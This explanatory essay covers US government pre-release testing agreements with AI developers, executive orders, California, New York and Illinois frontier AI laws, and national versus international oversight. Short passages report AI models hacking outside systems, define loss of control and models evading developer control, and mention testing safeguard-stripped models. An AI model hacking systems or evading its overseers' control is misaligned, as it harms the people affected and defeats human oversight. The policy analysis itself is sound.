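# Government testing agreements with AI companies, and the case for overseeing AI at the national level

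## What the testing agreements are and how they came about

Under a testing agreement, an AI company voluntarily lets a government body evaluate its models and do joint research with it. The US government announced the first two on 29 August 2024, one with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and one with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The agreements give the government access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the first agreement, saying that such testing should happen "at the national level". Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then the government's testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models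 not yet released to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Together with an executive order of June 2026, the agreements are the nearest thing the United States has to national oversight of its most advanced AI.

### Frontier models, and why governments want to see them early

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. The definition sets no fixed threshold for size or cost, and a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is far behind it now.

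That is a problem for officials, who need a threshold they can apply. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, addresses it by measuring only a model's skill at cyber operations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark. Developers cannot run that benchmark themselves, so the order invites them to ask the government whether a model qualifies. A model with alarming knowledge of biology but mediocre hacking skills would presumably fall outside the category.

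Cyberattacks are the AI danger that has most influenced the US government in 2026. Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw in a program before they can repair or exploit it, so a model that reads a large body of code and reports its weaknesses helps both, and their requests may look the same. With biological and chemical weapons, the worry is that a model could guide an amateur through steps that used to require a trained specialist.

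Loss of control means that a model does something its developer did not intend and cannot promptly stop. It was long the most speculative item on the list. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

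Why look before release, when a test afterwards would measure the same abilities? One reason is that release can be irreversible. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and nobody can call them back. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, but only after people have had the use of it, and at a high price to those who have come to rely on it. Early access also gives defenders a head start. The June order allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer passes it to "other trusted partners", who then get it early in order to secure critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities. (The 30 days run up to that handover, and so not necessarily up to the public launch.)

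The government also needs the developer's help, rather than just an ordinary account, because public versions come with safeguards. These are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A tester whose requests are all refused learns something about the safeguards but little about what the model could do if someone got past them. Only the developer can supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, and NIST reports that companies working with the US testers frequently do so.

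### What a voluntary agreement can compel

The agreements place no legal obligations on the companies that sign them. The 2024 documents are memorandums of understanding, written statements of what each side intends to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. A company that has signed can still withhold a model from the testers, release it against their advice or leave the arrangement. The testers send the company their findings, which may lead to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". Companies can also decline to sign. Meta, one of the largest US developers, appears in neither the 2024 announcement nor that of May 2026.

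Signing still matters because a standing agreement spares both sides from negotiating access for every model, which helps when a launch is weeks away. It also makes a refusal more conspicuous. The law firm Taft advised developers in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that taking part in the framework under the June order "may become an industry norm". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly argues that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a good deal of machinery, including the NSA's benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. Law firms have a commercial interest in finding implications in new rules, but a company that hopes for federal contracts would understandably hesitate to be the only one that stays out.

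The agreements do not take away the government's other powers. The June order expressly rules out reading its framework as authority for licensing, in which a product needs government permission before release, but a later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Ten days after the order was signed, the government used one of those powers to issue an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer. The government issued the directive even though it had spent the weeks before Fable's launch helping to test that model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

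### The testing bodies

The Commerce Department's AI testing center has had three names. The department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that matches President Trump's 29 September order telling the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

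The first renaming came with a change of direction. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The department said the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess both foreign and American systems, and guard US companies against burdensome regulation abroad. Testing continued, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that the emphasis on guidance and evaluations was unchanged, though it now served a light-touch approach to regulation. The second renaming changed very little besides the vocabulary. The list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence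 (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Neither version includes loss of control among its examples of risk, although the words "such as" leave room for it.

The center has stayed inside NIST under each of its names, which explains much about what it can and can't do. NIST is a measurement agency more than 120 years old. It develops tests, reference methods and standards, most of which industry adopts by choice. It is not a regulator, so it does not license products or fine the companies that make them. The center's testers can tell a company and the rest of the government how capable a model is, but they have no power of their own to stop its release. The center also does only part of the testing. Its own evaluations are unclassified, the NSA is responsible for the cyber benchmark under the June order, and the agreements of May 2026 provide for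 work in classified settings with evaluators from other agencies. Those agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes.

Britain's counterpart, UK AISI, started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the AI Security Institute. It has partnered with the US center since the first agreements, and it too tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

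### Who may make the rules

Congress makes national law in the United States, and the president and federal agencies carry it out. The president can direct the agencies by executive order. An order binds officials, but it can place a duty on a private company only where the Constitution or an act of Congress already grants the power to do so. The June 2026 directive bound Anthropic within hours because Congress had passed a statute on export controls. The testing framework from the same month is voluntary for developers.

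States don't need Congress's permission to legislate on safety, consumer protection and business within their borders, unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it. Several have legislated on AI, including California and New York, which have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted.

When state and federal law conflict, federal law prevails. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. Congress can write it expressly into a statute, or a court can infer it, for instance because nobody could obey both laws at once. How much state law is displaced depends on the kind of rule Congress has chosen. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, such as the minimum wage, which many states set higher. If Congress sets a federal ceiling instead, states may not go beyond the national rule. For example, a state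 generally can't require a nutrition panel on food that differs from the federal one.

Suppose Congress required every frontier developer to give the US center 30 days with a new model. California could still require 60 days, or publication of the results, if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Congress could also preempt state laws without replacing them, and the state rules would then lapse. People who argue over "federal preemption of AI law" often have different arrangements in mind.

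A testing agreement is not a law, so it does not preempt state laws. An executive order does not by itself preempt them either, so an administration that dislikes state rules has to go through the courts or Congress. The Trump administration has set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, and the department has intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Around the time of the June order, members of Congress from both parties released a discussion draft that would create a national framework and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

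### The order of events

The agreements grew out of voluntary commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the White House in July 2023. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, lists security testing before deployment first. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the memorandums, which provided for government testing. The companies also faced pressure from California, where legislators were due to vote, possibly that week, on a bill to regulate AI broadly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024).

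The arrangement continued after the change of president in 2025. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remain in effect on renegotiated terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the new deals of May 2026 a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first.

- July 2023: seven companies make voluntary safety pledges at the White House.
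- 29 August 2024: the US AI Safety Institute announces the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 3 June 2025: the Commerce Department renames the institute CAISI.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump orders agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to covered frontier models.
- 12 June 2026: the government imposes export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted them on 30 June, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
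- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign an accord on policing themselves, which Trump called "morally binding", Basu reported.
- 3 November 2026: midterm elections choose the Congress that will sit from January 2027.

### The decisions to make

Anyone who designs such a system, or wants to judge the one that exists, has to answer these questions:

1. Should the federal government oversee frontier models alone, or should the states keep a share?
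2. How much can one country's testers achieve when companies sell the same model around the world and rivals abroad build their own?
3. Is the testing there to keep the public safe, to protect national security or to keep US companies in the lead? A tester with one of these aims may run different tests from a tester with another.
4. What should the agreement settle about access, timing and secrecy?
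5. How can a tester find out what a model is able to do in the weeks before its release?
6. When a test finds danger, who decides what happens next, and by what legal power?
7. How does the testing body stay independent of the companies that supply its models and of the politicians who appoint its head, and how much should it publish?
8. What keeps companies cooperating under race dynamics, the pressure on each developer or country to spend less time on safety because a rival may get ahead?
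9. Which of these answers should Congress write into law, and which should stay in agreements that the parties can revise as the models change?

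## Deciding between state and federal oversight

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced its agreement with OpenAI, and California's legislature finished passing SB 1047, a bill that would have put legal duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The state Assembly had approved the bill the day before, and the Senate passed it by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill. Altman posted his remark about testing "at the national level" on X, also on the 29th.

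GZERO Media (2024) took the remark to be about regulation in general, and therefore a rebuke to California. That reading was reasonable, because OpenAI had written to Wiener eight days earlier to oppose the bill. But supporting national testing is different from believing that all AI regulation should be national. Someone can believe both that federal experts should test the models and that a state may require a company to publish its safety plans. People on both sides have often confused the two positions.

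### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million, and to expensively modified versions of them. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, have a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined critical harm to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition also covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, as well as other equally serious harms. Before release, the developer had to assess the finished model and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The developer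 could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, who could have sued. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to the public, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million.

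The bill created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds, but it did not create a state testing laboratory. Developers would do the testing, and private auditors would check their work. The bill required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, and it did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract or where federal law preempted it.

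### OpenAI's letter, Wiener's reply and the veto

In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of SB 1047 but opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government must regulate frontier models because AI matters so much to national security and competitiveness. He wrote that federal agencies have the weapons experts, and that states competing for the same few people would spread them too thin. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that SB 1047 might drive engineers and companies out of California. He would leave deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the building of data centers and power plants, among other issues, to the states.

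Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and the new board. Kwon did not name any safety duty that OpenAI could not carry out. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, and pointed out that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for a federal one. Wiener also thought the threat to leave made little sense, since the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its head office. In remarks reported in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener added that under the bill, the labs would do testing they had already promised to do.

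The industry was divided over the bill. Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its risks, and Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, said California should "probably" pass it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that size and cost are poor measures of danger. A small specialized model might be as harmful as a large one, while the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large one. Newsom sided with Wiener on whether a state should regulate AI, and was open to a different state law. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

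### The state laws that followed

Newsom signed the next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Senator Scott Wiener again wrote the bill, using principles from a working group Newsom had convened. His office said it put developers' voluntary commitments into law. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, but only California's is in force as of early December 2026.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) gives their shared definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying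 out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, in stages |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
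| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it decides that a model might be dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects the model's weights. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must cover and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and states to what extent outside evaluators took part.

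None of these laws contains SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The developer sets its own thresholds, and the state can penalize it for ignoring them but not for setting them too high. The penalties are also much smaller than SB 1047's. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, nonetheless considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

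New York has spent the autumn preparing to implement its AI safety law, the RAISE Act. A new state office opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The law will give the public limited transparency, because incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California also exempts them.

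### Five arguments for the federal level

One argument for federal oversight is that harm from AI can cross state lines. A model sold in one state is sold in all of them, and if someone used it to engineer a virus, some of the victims would live outside the state that regulated the model's developer. Each state therefore suffers only part of the harm that its own weak rules allow, so a government responsible for the whole country should set the rules. This is a good argument for a federal minimum, but not for a federal ceiling on state rules, because if California makes a developer more careful, people in Ohio who use the same model are safer too.

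The argument from secrecy is largely sound as a case for federal testing. To judge whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, a tester needs to know which steps are hard and which details governments keep secret. Federal agencies have that knowledge and employ people with the clearances to use it. But the three states have not proposed to test anything themselves, and an official needs no security clearance to check whether a company has published a framework or reported an incident within 72 hours. Kwon's worry about scarce specialists has some force, since SB 1047 reserved one of its board's nine seats for a weapons expert and New York is now hiring for two offices. Even so, lawyers and compliance staff will presumably do most of the work in those offices.

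State oversight can also raise compliance costs, because a developer that sells nationwide may have to follow fifty different sets of rules. The money it spends reconciling their definitions does not improve safety, and a single national rule could give the same protection for less. OpenAI (2025) warned that the roughly 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures might create a patchwork of rules.

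By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier safety laws with nearly the same definitions. Lawyers disagree about what to call the result. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describe a de facto national standard. So far, the laws add to one another's requirements without conflicting. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and a company that commissions an audit for Illinois breaks no rule in New York. Large developers can therefore comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point.

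State definitions of a frontier model could diverge. California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the state's definition, and the other states may not follow. Compliance costs would rise quickly if one state required a disclosure that another prohibited. For now, these costs fall mainly on companies that can afford them, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish a short document with each model.

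Because the strictest rule is easy to follow, the strictest state ends up governing everyone. Developers prefer to sell one model nationwide, and few could give up California, where, Newsom wrote, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based. California's rule then becomes, in effect, the rule in Texas, though Texans did not elect the people who wrote it. Answering the complaint about cost by telling companies to follow the strictest state strengthens the complaint that one state governs the rest.

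How much it should matter that a state's AI law affects people who can't vote there depends on what the law does. Under SB 1047, a California court could have kept a model from Texans who wanted it. SB 53 requires a company to post a document on its website, where Texans can read it too. Congress, where Texas has 40 votes, can override either kind of law if enough members agree. OpenAI's own objection can't have been simply that outsiders would make the rules, because in 2025 it proposed letting companies satisfy California's requirements by signing a European code.

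The final argument for federal oversight is that foreign governments deal with Washington. Kwon cited the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Seoul Declaration, three international statements on AI that the Biden administration had joined. On this argument, the federal government should set the policy because foreign partners need a single counterpart that can keep its commitments, and only the federal government can control exports or share secret findings with allies. This supports keeping those two powers federal, but it does not show that a California reporting deadline interferes with them. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect national security, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

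So the arguments from secrecy and diplomacy strongly support federal testers but give almost no reason to bar state law. The only arguments against state law itself are its cost and the strictest state's reach beyond its borders. The strength of both could change, depending on whether states begin to contradict one another and whether one of them again tries to block releases. Even if both happened, these arguments would favor replacing the state rules with a national one rather than having no rule.

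### What "leave it to Washington" has meant

Congress has still not passed a statute that requires frontier developers to test their models or disclose the risks. Wiener predicted this in August 2024, when Kwon asked California to leave the matter to the federal government. State leaders have made the same point each time they signed a law. Newsom's signing statement justified SB 53 by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois complained in July 2026 that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

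Until Congress acts, federal oversight consists of the voluntary testing agreements and the June 2026 framework, which focuses on cyber capabilities. The state definitions also cover biological weapons and models that escape control, and SB 53 is mandatory for any developer above its thresholds.

The agreements are also private. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, told GZERO Media in 2024 that the public did not know how much access the government would get or whether it could ask for a delay. Ball, who is not an enthusiast for regulation, called this "a troubling step in AI policy". His objection is stronger against any plan to replace a public law with such an agreement.

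A duty to disclose cannot replace testing either. A developer under SB 53 assesses its own models against its own thresholds, so it could publish a framework, follow it faithfully and still miss something that a federal tester with classified knowledge would have caught.

States can move sooner than Congress. SB 53 went from introduction to signature in less than nine months. States can also try different rules, which is why Americans have long praised them as laboratories of democracy. They can learn whether a rule is workable, including what an audit costs, whether competent auditors exist, and whether companies can recognize a reportable incident in time. But comparing states won't show how much a rule changes developers' behavior, because the same few companies sell the same models in all three states. If the Illinois audits make a developer more careful from 2028, it will be more careful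 in California too.

### How OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI moved from opposing a state safety law, to accepting one that its existing commitments would satisfy, to supporting three of them.

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it did either of two things. It could sign a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can adopt to show they comply with European law, or it could enter into "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". Lehane argued that this proposal would avoid duplication, and that federal bodies can carry out tests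 involving sensitive information that "a state simply cannot do".

OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI and had announced the week before that it intended to sign the European code, so under the letter's proposal it would have met California's requirements without doing anything more. A developer would only have had to enter into an agreement, even if the tests went badly or the public never learned the results.

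California adopted very little of this. SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules, but only for incident reporting, and only if the federal standard is about as strict. Illinois accepts equivalent federal standards more broadly, if they also require independent audits. A testing agreement doesn't qualify in either state because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document.

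By 15 July 2026 OpenAI had come to support the state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for what the company calls reverse federalism, in which states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard. Lehane endorsed published frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. OpenAI would still prefer a federal framework, and Lehane wrote that until one exists, states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews.

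That line is close to the distinction between testing a model and regulating its developer. OpenAI still holds, as it did in 2024, that the federal government should do the testing, but it no longer holds that states should keep out of frontier safety altogether. Lehane also conceded that the government was testing models before its own framework was complete, and that an "undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent system any more than a patchwork of state laws would.

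### One company under each arrangement

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has signed a testing agreement and given the US center early access to its new model. The testers found nothing alarming. The company has never published a safety framework and is about to release the model nationwide.

Under the federal agreement alone, the company faces no consequences for its conduct, because it has given the access it promised. The public has no document against which to judge that conduct, and no official can demand one.

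SB 1047 would have put the company in breach before training started, because the bill required a written protocol by then. If nobody had been harmed and no threat was imminent, the large fines would not have applied, but the attorney general could have asked a court to order compliance. The clean federal test result would have helped the company show that the model posed no unreasonable risk, but it would not have excused the missing protocol.

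The company is violating SB 53 today, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The transparency report due with the new model must summarize assessments made under the company's safety framework, so without a framework the company will probably commit a second violation on the day of release. The federal agreement is no defense, because although SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, a promise to let the government test a model does not stop a company from publishing its own framework. Giving the testers the model does not trigger any state duty either, since the law does not count access for evaluation as deployment. The company could cite the federal tests in its report as evidence of outside evaluation.

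New York will add its own penalty from 1 January 2027. Illinois will require the framework from 2028. From then on, if a company has no framework, an independent auditor will also have to report that, and the company will have to publish the auditor's report with any permitted redactions.

OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have reversed the result in California. The company would have counted as compliant because of its agreement, without writing the framework.

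The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill, is an example of how a legislature could give credit for a federal agreement without going so far. As introduced, it offered developers protection from liability for catastrophic harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. A federal testing agreement could help a developer qualify, but only if the developer had also produced a safety protocol and the agreement allowed the government to release information about its evaluations of models already on the market. The company in this example would get no protection. The bill's disclosure terms are much better for the public than those of the 2025 proposal, though protection from liability for mass deaths is a lot to give developers in return.

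Congress could change the outcome again. If it set a minimum standard that states could exceed, California's duty would survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June 2026 draft would suspend certain state laws for three years. If SB 53 were among them, the company would owe the public only what the federal law required in exchange. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) contends that no president or agency could suspend state laws in this way, and it has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025.

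### Does it matter that OpenAI gains?

A company has an obvious interest in praising federal oversight if it would rather have a voluntary agreement with a friendly agency than face a state attorney general who can sue. Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, told GZERO Media that sharing models with the government was "a very standard response to expected regulation". Kwon's letter fits that description. It listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported, to back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and pay for AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have placed a safety duty on OpenAI.

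A company's interest in federal oversight does not make its argument false, since federal agencies would have the classified knowledge even if OpenAI had never mentioned it. The charge of self-interest is more useful for spotting where a company claims more than its reasons support. A company concerned about expertise would ask for federal testers and accept state disclosure rules. One trying to avoid binding duties would oppose both state and federal laws and offer something voluntary. OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 looks more like an attempt to avoid binding duties, while its support for the state laws in 2026, including audits, looks more like concern about expertise.

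OpenAI gave up fairly little by changing its position. By July 2026 California's law had been in force for half a year, New York's had been enacted and Pritzker had just signed the one in Illinois, so OpenAI was endorsing rules it would have to follow anyway. A developer that already bears the cost of compliance also has reason to want its rivals to bear it. Still, OpenAI could have asked Congress to override the state laws without replacing them, but Lehane suggested that Congress build on them and asked for federal requirements on audits, incident reporting, security and whistleblowers. Those requirements would bind OpenAI, and its critics can hold it to these specific proposals when Congress takes up a bill.

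## Deciding between national and international oversight

Altman's phrase "at the national level" can exclude foreign and international bodies as easily as state legislatures. Yet in May 2023 he and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had proposed an international agency for the most powerful AI systems. The two positions are compatible because, in their essay *Governance of superintelligence*, companies would start with voluntary steps, individual countries would then make rules, and an international authority might eventually follow.

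The argument that harm crosses state lines favored federal oversight over California's, but it also supports international oversight, because harm crosses national borders too. A case for national oversight therefore has to rest on something that national governments have and international bodies lack.

### Four reasons to prefer a national body

Legal power is the most obvious argument for national oversight. A government can fine a company on its soil or order it to stop selling a product, while an international body usually has to ask a government to do so. The June export directive to Anthropic is an example of a government using this power. But the US center's testing agreements are voluntary, so it has no more legal power to make Anthropic submit to testing than the British testers do. Legal power matters once a test has gone badly, and even then it depends on where a company sells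 as well as where it has its offices. The European Union, for example, can fine an American developer that does business there.

The need for secret intelligence is a better reason to keep testing national. It favored federal testers over state ones, and it also counts against international ones. Governments hesitate to share what they know about making weapons even with friendly countries, and none would share it with an organization of nearly 200 members. Weapons tests therefore belong with national bodies or a few close allies. Other tests need far less secret information. To find out whether a model deceives its operators, for example, a tester mainly needs skill, computing power and good access to the model.

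National bodies are also supposed to be faster. The June order gives the US government up to 30 days with a covered model, whereas the international network of government institutes took from November 2024 to July 2026 to finish its first guidance document. The comparison is a little unfair because the network negotiates over methods and does not run a laboratory. An international laboratory with a standing agreement could probably test a model as quickly as an American one, but responding to a bad result would be slow if governments with different interests had to agree on what to do.

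Finally, companies worry about trade secrets and model weights, since rivals might steal them from any additional tester. Testers can work remotely while the weights stay on the company's servers, but a version of the model without safeguards is also sensitive, as is any list of ways around those safeguards. How much this matters depends on who the testers are. OpenAI already works with British officials, but it would presumably object to inspectors who answered to the Chinese government. The risk of theft is therefore a strong argument against a worldwide agency but only a weak one against sharing the work among allies.

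### What national testing misses

A national tester can test unreleased models only from developers that cooperate with it. The US center's agreements are with American companies, and it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after Z.ai published the weights.

This limits how much an American test can improve safety. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a company holds back a dangerous hacking ability because of an American test, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability about half a year later. Defenders can do a lot in that time, but extending it would take an arrangement that included China.

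Countries with no leading developer complain instead that they face the risks without access to the models. In Germany, people debated whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. In June 2026 the German National Security Council decided to create a national AI security institute. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government has yet to settle the institute's mandate or what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. The institute will also need foreign companies to give it access to their models. Germany may get this access because it is a large market, but a small country acting alone has much less to offer.

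National bodies may also serve national rivalry. According to NIST, the US center's official tasks include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The center can still test honestly, but a foreign government might reasonably wonder whether the center would tell it about a flaw in an American model as promptly as one in a Chinese model.

### Proposals for an international agency

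The OpenAI essay modeled its proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect AI systems, test whether they met safety standards, require audits and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find those projects. Countries would keep control of other matters, such as what a chatbot may say.

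*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Countries would regulate their own developers, and the organization would check whether each country's rules and enforcement met an agreed standard. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and would restrict exports of the specialized chips that AI needs. In civil aviation, a United Nations agency similarly audits how well each country supervises its airlines.

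Certification avoids much of the secrecy problem because inspectors would need to know only that competent national testers had examined a model, not the classified details. The United States might well fail such an inspection today, because its testing is voluntary and the White House does not plan to publish the framework for its reviews, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*.

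The main objection to any such agency is that the United States and China, whose consent it most needs, have the least reason to agree. Without them, it would miss most frontier developers. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that his government would resist measures that stifled AI, though he also said the technology's "bad elements" needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, called for AI to remain under human control, but that falls well short of inviting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

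Trager and colleagues intend the trade penalties to make refusal expensive, which could work on a middle-sized country. The penalties would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips and whose market few exporters could abandon. Inspection would also be harder than in the nuclear case, because uranium is scarce and detectable, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Better chip monitoring might make inspection easier, and American opposition might soften, perhaps after a serious accident. In the meantime, someone has to test the models that companies are about to release.

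### The arrangements in between

Three existing arrangements go beyond a single country without creating a global agency. Only the European one gives officials legal power over developers.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it can require of a company | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing | First guidance document finished in July 2026 |
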